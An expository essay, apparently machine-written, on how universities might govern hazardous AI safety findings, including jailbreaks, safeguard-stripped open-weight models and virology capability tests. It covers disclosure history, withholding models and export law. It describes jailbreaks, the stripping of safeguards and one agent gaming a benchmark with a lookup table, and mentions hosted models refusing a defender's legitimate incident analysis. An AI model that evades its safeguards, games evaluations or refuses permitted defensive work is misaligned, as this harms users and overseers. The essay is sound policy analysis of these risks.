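# Can universities handle hazardous AI safety findings under open research norms?

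## What counts as a hazardous AI safety finding, and what open university research means

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Most of its results are as safe to publish as any other computer science. A small share are hazardous findings, which are results that could materially help someone cause serious harm if they became widely known or available. Examples include a working way to bypass a chatbot's safeguards and an altered copy of a model that answers questions the original would refuse.

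Universities do a good deal of this research, and they do it openly. They publish, they admit students from every country, and most refuse secret work. Academics rely on this openness to check research and train new researchers. Hazardous findings are hard to handle this way because posting the paper with its code and data, the normal next step, also spreads the danger.

### Why safety research produces dangerous results

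Showing that a model is safe is harder than showing that it is good at chemistry, which only requires showing it doing chemistry. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that safety research has to supply evidence about what a system must not do "even when pushed", including by hostile users, so someone has to try to make the system fail. Navaie adds that if a model behaves well 99.9% of the time, the informative part is the 0.1% of cases where it failed. A list of those cases also shows an attacker what works.

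In biology, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Each of its three tasks corresponds to a step someone might take towards obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. One asks the agent to get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies apply to customers' orders. Measuring that ability requires having agents attempt it, and each success produces an answer that gets past the screen. Excluding the prompts that some models refused, the agents outscored the median human expert on all three tasks, though they were weakest on screening, where there is no published protocol to copy. Liu and colleagues tell test builders to measure capabilities that could empower an attacker "while minimizing information hazards". These aims conflict, because removing dangerous material from a test makes it less informative about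 dangerous capabilities.

Testers also need to work without safeguards, since a filter hides the ability they want to measure. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, assessed two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the filter on biological content was off for the whole week. A university group that studies an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download) may have to remove the safeguards itself, and it then holds a model without them. *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of dangerous knowledge that persists beneath a model's safety training, covers training that makes models comply with harmful requests. Its ethics statement recommends access controls, logging and institutional review wherever researchers handle the resulting "hazardous checkpoints" (saved copies of a model).

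### Capabilities, safeguards and software flaws

Such work can give a group a measurement of a dangerous capability, a way around a safeguard, or a software vulnerability found with AI. These findings differ in what an outsider gains from them and, most importantly, in who can repair the damage.

A measured capability is a fact about what a model can do. SecureBio's newer GPT-5.5 version scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory virology, and beat every human expert who had taken it. Pannu (2025) had already told the House of Representatives in written testimony that some language models outperform expert virologists on the test. It is less clear how much such a score reveals about a real attack. The test leaves out overtly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a companion test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts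 selected for their potential use in weapons, but it too measures knowledge of laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Neither test puts a person in a laboratory. A high score is therefore good reason to worry about what a model could teach, but weak evidence that someone it taught would succeed in an attack. If only the score is published, a would-be attacker mostly learns which model to ask, while the developer and governments learn that they have something to fix.

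A jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, is more directly usable. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), skilled attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. Publishing another jailbreak may therefore add little for skilled attackers, who have their own, but it would give everyone else a tested method they didn't have to develop. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can patch it for all users at once. This isn't possible with open-weight models. According to CFG's *Beyond the binary*, once released "they cannot be contained", and others can retrain them to get round their safeguards. Misuse of these models is also harder to trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* (2026).

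When an AI finds a software vulnerability, the flaw is in someone else's program rather than in the AI, and criminals can use the same AI to find such flaws. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) describes AI systems that discover exploitable flaws, and an AI agent that placed in the top 5% of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. The program's maintainers can write a fix, but the danger lasts until users install it.

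### The finding and the materials behind it

"This model outscored the virologists" is a finding. The materials behind it are the test questions, the model's answers, the prompts, the code and the weights. A group can publish the finding and withhold some or all of the materials.

Some researchers already publish their findings while withholding hazardous details. SecureBio published its paper on the Virology Capabilities Test but keeps several later biology tests non-public. Its GPT-5.5 assessment quotes one of the model's replies with the dual-use objective and the correct answers replaced by bracketed placeholders. *DANGERLENS* reports aggregate results, with the raw prompts and completions kept under controlled access. Navaie proposes a ladder with four levels, running from full publication through redaction and access for vetted outsiders to delayed release. Navaie compares this with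 how drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not instructions for synthesising the drug.

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies report usually known as the Corson report, drew a similar distinction. Its panel, led by Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, thought that published basic science rarely had direct military use. It thought the "recipe", the series of practical steps that turns a principle into a product, needed protecting. The panel took some comfort from how hard recipes are to pass on. People seldom convey know-how in writing or in a short conversation, so a visitor has to spend months working in the lab to learn it.

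That reassurance does not apply to AI, because a jailbreak may be a few lines of text and a modified model is a file. Anyone who gets the file has a complete, working model without needing an apprenticeship. Withholding the materials therefore gives more protection than it did in 1982, and a leak does more harm.

Withholding a finding does not always remove the hazard, either. The same panel observed that the most important fact about a technology is probably that it exists, because proof that something can be done gives others the confidence to start on their own version. Shea (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, describes a similar problem in biology. Australian researchers working on rodent fertility altered a mousepox virus and inadvertently found that it could infect vaccinated mice. Critics objected to publishing the result because of its weapons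 potential. Even a one-sentence summary of such a result reveals much of what matters.

Withholding also makes results harder to check, and checks are already rare in this field. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to people), Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The study is small and only one person coded the papers, but ten zeros would be very unlikely if papers commonly cited such checks.

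### What openness means on a campus

Openness at a university covers several practices that tend to be kept or lost together: researchers publish without needing anyone's permission, students and staff take part whatever their nationality, examiners and later readers can see a thesis, and other scholars can test the results. MIT's faculty committee report *In the Public Interest* (2002) defends openness on the usual grounds that it exposes students to the most current knowledge and lets scholars build on and evaluate each other's work. It therefore recommends, for example, that no student should need a security clearance to do thesis research and that the campus should hold no documents marked "no foreign nationals".

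Companies and government laboratories also do research, but they are used to secrecy. The National Academies panel gave two reasons why universities differ. Only universities combine research with degree programmes, so restricting a project also restricts somebody's education. Universities have also never built the broad access controls that other research bodies use to protect sensitive information. A professor who decides to keep a hazardous model secret may have nowhere secure to keep it, and shares the building with students who came because they could attend any seminar. The panel thought that monitoring foreign students' movements on campus was logistically impractical.

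Openness in this sense does not require a professor to post every file. The freedom to publish belongs to researchers, and they have always decided which data and drafts to include in a paper. Problems arise when someone else can veto publication, when only some nationalities may see the work, or when the paper leaves out what a reader would need to believe the result.

### From wartime secrecy to NSDD-189

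American scientists have tried secrecy before, at first on their own initiative. In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists tried to stop publication on uranium fission by voluntary agreement. Leading American and British colleagues agreed, but Frédéric Joliot, a prominent physicist in France, refused, and his refusal was enough to make this first attempt fail. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* records that papers kept appearing for about another year. According to *Scientists with a secret* in Physics Today, the physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only after more than a year.

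War brought secrecy on a much larger scale. Killian (1982), in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*, counts more than 800 wartime research contracts, worth over $330 million, between the federal research office and nonprofit institutions, mainly universities. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar, began with an allocation of 50 staff and had nearly 4,000 by the end of the war. The FBI had to investigate all of them before they could get clearance. Killian judged the universities' security record admirable. This record shows that universities can keep secrets, but they relied on guards and clearances to do it, and few of their scientists wanted to keep those conditions.

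After the war most of the secret projects closed. The scientists wanted to return to places where they and their graduate students could work freely, and in Killian's words "practically all universities banned secret work from their campuses". The surviving projects, such as the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, continued under university management but away from campus. This account is slightly oversimplified, even for MIT, where Killian was president from 1948 to 1959. Separating secret work from the campus took a generation. According to MIT's own history, a campus electronics laboratory took on more classified work during the 1950s, another laboratory had a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s, and a social science centre dismantled its last room for classified files only in 1972.

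The US government then tried to restrict the sharing of research because it was worried about the Soviet Union. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how, in early 1980, officials told the organisers of a conference on computer memory that they would need an export licence before admitting scientists from the Communist bloc. According to the National Academies, officials also told university microelectronics researchers working under Defense Department contracts that export rules covered the release of their results.

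The Corson panel was the scientific establishment's answer, though the Defense Department helped pay for it. Its brief from the National Academies listed artificial intelligence among the fields it might examine. After secret intelligence briefings, the panel reported that it had seen no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a significant loss of critical technology. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying a little of it. It also defined a narrow "gray area" between the two for technologies that met four strict tests, among them rapid development and a significant near-term military benefit to the Soviet Union. A contract for research in this area could bar nationals of designated countries from taking part directly, or give the funding agency 60 days to comment on a manuscript, but the agency could not order changes.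 The panel called its general strategy "security by accomplishment", meaning that the country would stay safe by inventing faster than its rivals could copy.

Three years later President Reagan cited the study in *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive better known as NSDD-189. It made classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research, except where statutes provide otherwise. The directive left out the gray area. According to FAS's *Dale Corson*, it "imperfectly reflected" the panel's report.

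The panel based its reassurance on evidence about leaks to one rival state, which needed factories and years of procurement to turn a scientific result into a weapon. A jailbreak requires neither, and the threat may be an individual with a laptop. The United States' ability to out-invent a rival state, which gave the panel confidence, offers little protection against such a person. The panel's account of how restrictions affect teaching and criticism depends much less on who the adversary is.

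### Two findings and four routes

A hypothetical research group at an American university consists of a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and three doctoral students, two of whom are foreign nationals. The group has two hazardous findings.

Finding A is a jailbreak of a hosted commercial model. The developer can patch it once notified. The sensitive materials are the prompts.

Finding B is a modified open-weight model with its safeguards removed, together with a set of test questions that show what the model can do in virology. Nobody can patch this one, and if the group posts the weights, it can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. The original model is already public, so somebody else could make the same modifications, but the group's version would save them the work.

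The group has four options for each finding. It can publish the paper and the materials together. It can delay publication to give whoever can fix the problem time to do so. It can publish the paper but give only vetted people controlled access to the materials. Or it can move the work off campus to a separate laboratory, like those that took in universities' secret projects after 1945.

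## Judging the danger of a finding, and who should judge it

The choice among the four routes depends on how much harm a finding could do and whether withholding part of it would prevent that harm. Researchers often judge both by the habits of their own field, which vary between fields. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security, where publishing flaws is routine, published a way to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called this irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use this case in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* to warn AI researchers against borrowing another field's habits without checking that its assumptions hold.

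### Five questions about a finding

A reviewer has to ask who could misuse the finding, how much it adds to what is already available, how soon others would find it, whether defenders can act on it, and whether anyone could undo its release.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A state weapons laboratory may be able to make the discovery itself, and someone with no technical skill may be unable to use it. Who is in the zone depends on what the group releases. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. The prompts in finding A take no skill to use, so they would help almost anyone who has no jailbreak of their own. Finding B's weights would help people who can run a downloaded model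 but can't retrain one. Those people would still need laboratory skills and materials to act on the model's virology advice. Few of them have both, but one who did could cause far more harm than most jailbreakers.

How much a finding adds depends on what attackers can already do. Skilled attackers already break hosted models often, so finding A gives them little. For finding B, the baseline is the original open-weight model, which anyone can retrain. The group's copy saves an attacker the work of removing the safeguards, which could be an afternoon or three months of trial and error. The group knows how long it took, and few outside reviewers would. The test questions need to be judged separately. With the answer key attached, they are also a short, expert-checked guide to practical problems in virology, and there may be no other like it.

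Withholding a finding can only help until someone else discovers it, and for some capabilities that time is shrinking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In July 2026 the institute reported that the leading open-weight models, which can be downloaded, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap could be different in virology, but a dangerous capability that only closed models have today may well appear in an open-weight model within a year.

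Defenders benefit from a publication only if a fix exists and reaches the people at risk. For finding A, the developer only has to change one service. Nobody can fix finding B's model, but DNA synthesis companies can tighten their screening and developers can remove dangerous material from the next model's training data. To do this, they need to know the model's score and perhaps see some of the questions, but the weights do little for them. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear engineering, where the blueprint for a centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

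A patch can undo the release of finding A's prompts by making them useless, even if they stay online. Nothing similar works for finding B's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that users can keep sharing weights even after hosting sites take them down. A group that wrongly withholds weights can still release them later, which is a reason to require stronger evidence for posting weights than for posting almost anything else.

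On these answers, finding A is dangerous mainly until the developer patches it, so the group should tell the developer first and can be fairly open after the patch. Finding B has three parts. The score is useful to defenders and nearly useless to attackers, the questions are riskier, and the weights mostly help attackers of limited skill. A reviewer who gives a single verdict on the whole project will get at least one part wrong.

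### Does withholding reduce misuse?

All this assumes that withholding work makes misuse less likely, which many researchers dispute. The argument intensified in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed an argument from software security, that attackers will build their own version anyway and defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built and released a replica of GPT-2 to show how easy it was.

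Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the comparison with software fails because AI misuse is often harder to fix. Programmers can often remove a software flaw completely within weeks and deliver the patch through automatic updates. AI misuse often exploits people's habits. Criminals once faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no update can stop people trusting a voice they know. Software that detects AI output is of limited help because attackers can train their systems to evade it, and running it on phone calls would mean surveillance and false alarms. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their conclusion leaves out the other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, which could outweigh that harm.

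This argument rests on examples and was written when fake text was the main worry. It fits finding B well but finding A badly, because a jailbreak of a hosted model is much closer to a software flaw. Even so, the developer's patch may block the particular prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

Kapoor and colleagues object that many warnings about open models never establish the models' "marginal risk", meaning the extra danger compared with closed models or existing tools such as web search. A full assessment has six steps: identifying the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence of added risk, considering how easily society could defend against it, and stating the assumptions. Six of the seven misuse studies they checked were incomplete. They consider those six insufficient to show an increased risk, but don't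 call them wrong.

The method can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a lot in fake sexual images of real people, which the models had made easy to produce and which were hard to stop. Some of their evidence is now out of date. They cited two studies from 2024 that found language models gave little more help with biological attacks than the internet did, but newer models outscore expert virologists on practical questions. Their low rating for flaw-finding depended partly on attackers having no known successes at it with open models, and on defenders continuing to have better tools. A reviewer in late 2026 should keep the method's six steps and redo the ratings.

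The two papers disagree most sharply about whether a group may say "someone else will publish this soon". Shevlane and Dafoe reject that argument, along with the related one that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like to see "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise ten groups could each publish a tenth of a recipe and each truthfully report a small marginal risk. But a group that ignored what is already public would withhold things that any attacker can download. A sensible group would take into account what is already public, which it cannot change, and disregard what rivals might release later. Finding B is therefore less dangerous because the original model is public, but not because another laboratory might post its own stripped copy.

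Commey asks a different question, which is whom withholding delays. The paper models a laboratory that already has a dangerous but useful AI model. If the laboratory withholds it, other people look for substitutes by stealing it, copying it, buying access through intermediaries or waiting for a rival's release. Each kind of actor finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ per year. After t years the chance of still not having one is e^(−λt). Releasing the model at the start therefore adds

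q × e^(−λt)

to that actor's expected capability at time t, where q is how useful the model is to them.

In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a λ of 0.95, so they wait just over a year on average for a substitute. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software, have a λ of 0.70 and wait about seventeen months. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year release adds 0.39q for the adversaries and 0.50q for the defenders. The main result is that withholding leaves adversaries with an advantage whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. The best reason to withhold is the threat from opportunists, who would hardly ever find a substitute. Their λ is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the whole of q.

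Commey does not conclude that release is better. The paper compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the inputs. Controlled access came out best in 2.5% of combinations where opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% where it was in the highest. The model treats access as all or nothing, assumes that each actor's search is independent of the others', and assumes that sophisticated adversaries can always strip safeguards. Nobody has measured its most important inputs, including how long actors take to find a substitute. Reviewers can use the model to decide what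 to estimate, but it is a poor guide to which policy to choose.

Restrictions have hindered a defender in at least one real case, though one case can't show how often this happens. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its response team tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse the attack, but the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines.

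Finding B is an unusual case for this model, and a worse candidate for release than readers might conclude from the headline percentages. Its safeguards are already gone, so posting it would amount to releasing open weights with minimal restrictions, the policy that won least often. Sophisticated adversaries would gain little from the group's copy because they can remove the original model's safeguards themselves. Most defenders have no use for it, so nearly all the gain would go to opportunists.

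### How fast AI can rebuild what a paper leaves out

Researchers could once protect a method by withholding its code, because rebuilding it took expertise and months of work. AI agents have made some of that work much easier. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could rebuild three AI tools used in biology. Each agent received the training data, either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper, and 12 hours on one graphics processor without internet access. The researchers then compared one function of each rebuilt tool with the same function in the original.

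One of the tools designs small molecules, and its code has never been public. All four agents matched its published score to within about 2%, even with only the abstract. On ProteinMPNN, a well-known program for designing protein sequences, the best agent also matched the original from the abstract alone, while the weakest averaged 68% of the original's score. Attempts cost $13 to $31 on average. None of the agents clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three tools. One scored about 100% on it by returning known protein structures from a lookup table. More time might have helped, since RFdiffusion3's own training code also scored zero in 12 hours.

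These results probably overstate how exposed a withheld method is. The score for the molecule tool was the share of its outputs that were chemically valid, which is an easy standard to meet. The agents may also have remembered ProteinMPNN from their training, as an automated check found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the molecule tool. Every agent also received the training data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not by itself keep control of a tool, and suggest more work on controlling data.

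Code still matters in other work. According to *RECLAIM* (2026), agents reproduce the results of machine learning papers considerably less often when no code is available, although an earlier effort it cites found that people could reproduce 162 of 255 papers without it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes two agents that tried to reproduce a published table of social science results. From the methods section alone, they got the direction and statistical significance right in 69% and 78% of cases, but they needed the original code to match every number. An attacker seldom needs an exact match, because a version that roughly works is enough.

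None of these experiments involved a jailbreak or the removal of safeguards, and some models will refuse such work. Claude Fable 5 refused even to rebuild the biology tools, although the four other agents went ahead. Still, the group should assume that anyone with a capable agent can rebuild a simple method from a clear description. If the paper explains finding A well enough to convince a specialist, an agent can probably write new prompts that work. Withholding the original prompts therefore gives little protection until the developer has patched the weakness. Reviewers should read the methods section as closely as the list of files.

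### Ethics boards and the limits of their remit

Somebody has to answer the five questions. The professor knows the work best but wants to publish it and may know little virology. Most people would next think of the university's ethics board, which already reviews research for harm.

An ethics board is the wrong body to judge how dangerous a finding is. American ethics boards protect people who take part in research. Under the federal rule on their approvals, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as effects on public policy. There is a good reason for this, since a board that could stop a study because it disliked where the results might lead would have enormous power over research. But the rule also excludes almost everything that makes finding B dangerous. If the group paid virologists to answer its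 test questions for comparison with the model, the board would check the virologists' consent and privacy, but not whether the questions could help someone make a weapon. If the study had no human participants, the board wouldn't review it.

Changing the rule would not be enough. Few boards have members who could tell an old jailbreak from a new one, and a board without the expertise to judge a study tends to refuse it or ask for delay. A refusal is also hard to challenge, because under the same regulations university officials may not approve a study the board has rejected.

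### Review of dangerous biology

Biologists have more experience of judging hazardous knowledge. In 2012, during a dispute over two papers on H5N1 influenza, the United States adopted a policy on dual-use life science research, which could serve both good and harmful ends. That system is now in transition. An executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, sets out the rules that followed. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the new policy is based on what the research could lead to, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens.

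The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that could seriously harm society by making a biological agent more harmful in one of seven ways, such as helping it spread more easily or resist vaccines. Research that only might have such a result can go ahead after review. Before applying for money, researchers must state in writing whether their project qualifies. Their institution must have a review body of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest, which works with the researcher to assess the risks and benefits. A single federal body, independent of the funding agencies' own reviewers, then makes a recommendation, within 90 days where possible. It can audit up to a quarter of the "no risk" statements each year.

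The policy also covers surprises, like the mousepox result. If funded work turns out to meet the definition, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can lead to a loss of eligibility for federal life science funding for up to five years.

No other judge considered here has comparable powers, but even these do not cover finding B. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it uses software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. That condition covers research done abroad, so the group's two foreign students would not trigger it. The policy would apply if somebody proposed to make an agent designed in such research. For now, the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology.

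The policy also does little about publication. It controls which experiments receive money, but its provisions on papers are mostly advice that authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks and that journals could consider a stricter review. AI safety needs controls on publication more than on experiments, because the experiment is often harmless and the danger arises when the group releases the result.

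A university could still copy the review body for AI work if it added people who understand how models are trained, but it should be wary of copying the incentives. The policy punishes researchers who miss a hazard, while a needless report takes only time, so the cautious choice is to report everything. Pauses can also be long, since the new policy appeared more than fourteen months after the executive order and did not end the suspension. Under *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice that the National Institutes of Health issued on 28 July, projects already flagged would stay paused until the agency had set its own requirements. The notice gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance, but the policy gives them 180.

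### The cryptography precedent

Cryptographers tried a much lighter arrangement in the early 1980s, with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, as the reviewer. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, traces the scheme to a series of clashes. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing privately, warned the organisers of a symposium that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The symposium went ahead, though some professors presented their students' papers to secure their universities' support. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and withdrew it after protests.

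A study group of academics, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because it had not sought security clearance and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. It recommended voluntary prepublication review, in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return the papers promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply.

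By 1982 the voluntary scheme had handled about 46 papers. The NSA thought that two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The burden on research was small, at least among people who chose to take part. But the scheme didn't cover papers by people who stayed out, and the NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. Davida, the only member of the study group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. Relations between the NSA and academics stayed difficult. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records that NSA reviews of material for open meetings provoked conflict.

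The NSA also had a stake in the outcome, because good public cryptography made it harder to read foreign messages. In 1980, before the scheme began, the agency told the National Science Foundation that the likely results of two research proposals would seriously harm national security if published. The proposals came from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method, and the foundation funded both. Secrecy also created a security risk, since businesses needed strong encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage. The NSA was badly placed to weigh that risk because its job is to read other people's messages.

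Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, and a government reviewer that understood the subject thoroughly. AI has far more researchers and no single equivalent of the NSA. For finding A, the closest equivalent is the model's developer, which knows the system and can fix it. But the developer also has a commercial reason to dislike papers that show its safeguards failing, so the group should seek its technical advice without giving it a veto.

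### A named committee with a signed record

In July 2026 Navaie proposed a procedure for AI safety research. Any group that wants to withhold something would convene a committee of the principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and at least one outside expert in the subject. If people will use the result to justify deploying an AI system or setting policy, the committee would have to be a standing body that keeps minutes, much like an ethics board.

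For each restriction, the members complete and sign a record with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible that is, and how much harm to expect;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which level of disclosure the committee has chosen;
5. a date or condition for looking at the decision again.

If any part is missing, the committee may refuse the restriction. A public log lists what kinds of material the group has withheld, at what level, until when, and who signed. Anyone can object that a restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that the review date has passed. A second committee then hears the case, and at least half its members must be new.

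The proposal addresses failings that the other bodies do not. It brings in outside experts for each case, allows appeals, and sets a review date so that a cautious decision doesn't become permanent through neglect. For finding B, the committee could include both a virologist and someone who trains models, which neither an ethics board nor a panel of five biologists would guarantee.

The committee system also has weaknesses. The principal investigator is one of perhaps three members and knows far more about the project than the others. Up to half of an appeal committee can be people who made the original decision. Challengers will usually have to argue without seeing the withheld material. Signing by name should make members more careful, but it may also make them more timid, because they have more to fear from releasing something dangerous than from withholding something harmless. Navaie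 tried a related scoring system on eight existing papers, but this did not test how a committee would behave.

The most serious gap is that the committee meets only when somebody proposes a restriction. A professor who sees no danger in posting finding B's weights can post them without asking anyone, and an incomplete record counts against withholding. The procedure therefore guards against needless secrecy much better than against reckless release. A university could close the gap by requiring the same five-part record whenever a project removes a model's safeguards or measures a dangerous capability, even if the group plans to publish everything.

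## When university research is outside export controls

If a committee leaves the prompts from finding A out of the paper, their status under United States export law may also change. Export controls require a licence before certain goods, software and technical information can go to certain countries or people. Most university research falls outside these controls under the fundamental research exclusion (the exclusion), which covers research results that the researchers intend to publish. A group that withholds part of a project for safety can lose the exclusion for that part.

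### What NSDD-189 promises

Universities still cite NSDD-189 to explain the exclusion, as Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* does. The 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It contrasts this with proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies and governments usually restrict. Agencies should leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive's means of control is classification, and agencies should decide whether a project needs it before they award the grant.

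The directive ends with an exception for statutes, which *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a loophole. A cover memorandum to Cabinet officers stressed the exception, noting that agencies kept whatever powers Congress had expressly given them over unclassified information. In 2010 the Defense Department reaffirmed the directive but widened the exception. According to Aftergood (2010), in *DoD Affirms Policy on Open Research*, the department's memo allowed for restrictions required by statutes, regulations or executive orders. An administration can issue regulations and executive orders without a new vote in Congress.

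NSDD-189 protects researchers less than its reputation suggests. It restrains the agencies that fund research, so it doesn't apply to work without federal funding or to restrictions that researchers choose for themselves. It also doesn't override export law. *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the notice announcing the current version of the exclusion, records a comment that classification was the only permissible way to restrict government-funded research. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls on most civilian technology, replied that this was "incorrect" and that it could control unclassified technology too. Researchers' protection from export controls comes from the bureau's own regulations.

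### Exports inside a laboratory

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything in the United States is subject to them unless an exemption applies. Transferring an item that is subject to the EAR may require a licence, depending on what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it, but many transfers need none. If an item is exempt, its owner has no obligations under the EAR.

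An export can happen without anything leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* defines the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export." The bureau's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items* explains that the release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons for this purpose. If the two foreign students in the hypothetical group are on student visas, the professor could export controlled source code by showing it to them on a screen. The students would have to see the code, because the bureau does not count unused access as an export.

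The exclusion lets most university laboratories ignore these controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security also published questions and answers, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), under the same title as its 2016 notice. According to them, a foreign graduate student needs no licence to work on fundamental research, as long as any information given to the researchers is also meant for publication.

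### The exclusion clause by clause

Section 734.8(a) of the EAR (15 CFR 734.8(a)) excludes technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. The words "arise during" extend the exclusion to interim results and methods as well as the finished paper. The inclusion of software matters a great deal for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2015 draft covered only "technology". Thirty-two commenters objected that researchers may express their findings in code as well as in ordinary language, and the bureau agreed.

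Paragraph (c) defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security ...". The definition does not mention universities, so research at a company laboratory can qualify. The bureau presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, but drops the presumption if the research does not meet the definition.

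Paragraph (b) explains what it means to intend to publish. Results qualify "to the extent that" the researchers are free to publish them without restriction, so a single project can have some results inside the exclusion and others outside it. The paragraph then lists the kinds of prepublication review that leave the intention intact:

- a review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily;
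- a sponsor's review solely to make sure that the paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied;
- a review of work by scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), under whatever system the agency or center uses.

The word "solely" matters when a company pays for the research. The company may check a draft for its own secrets, but if it will also consider keeping the researchers' new results as trade secrets, the research is no longer fundamental. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, this applies even if the company would need the researchers' voluntary cooperation to keep the results secret. University of California guidance makes the same distinction.

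Government sponsors have more latitude under Note 3 to paragraph (b). In one of the bureau's examples, the Defense Department has ninety days to review each paper, and foreign nationals need its approval to join the project. Exporting the results in compliance with those terms is still outside the EAR. A group that breaks the terms by sending results abroad risks export penalties as well as penalties for breach of contract.

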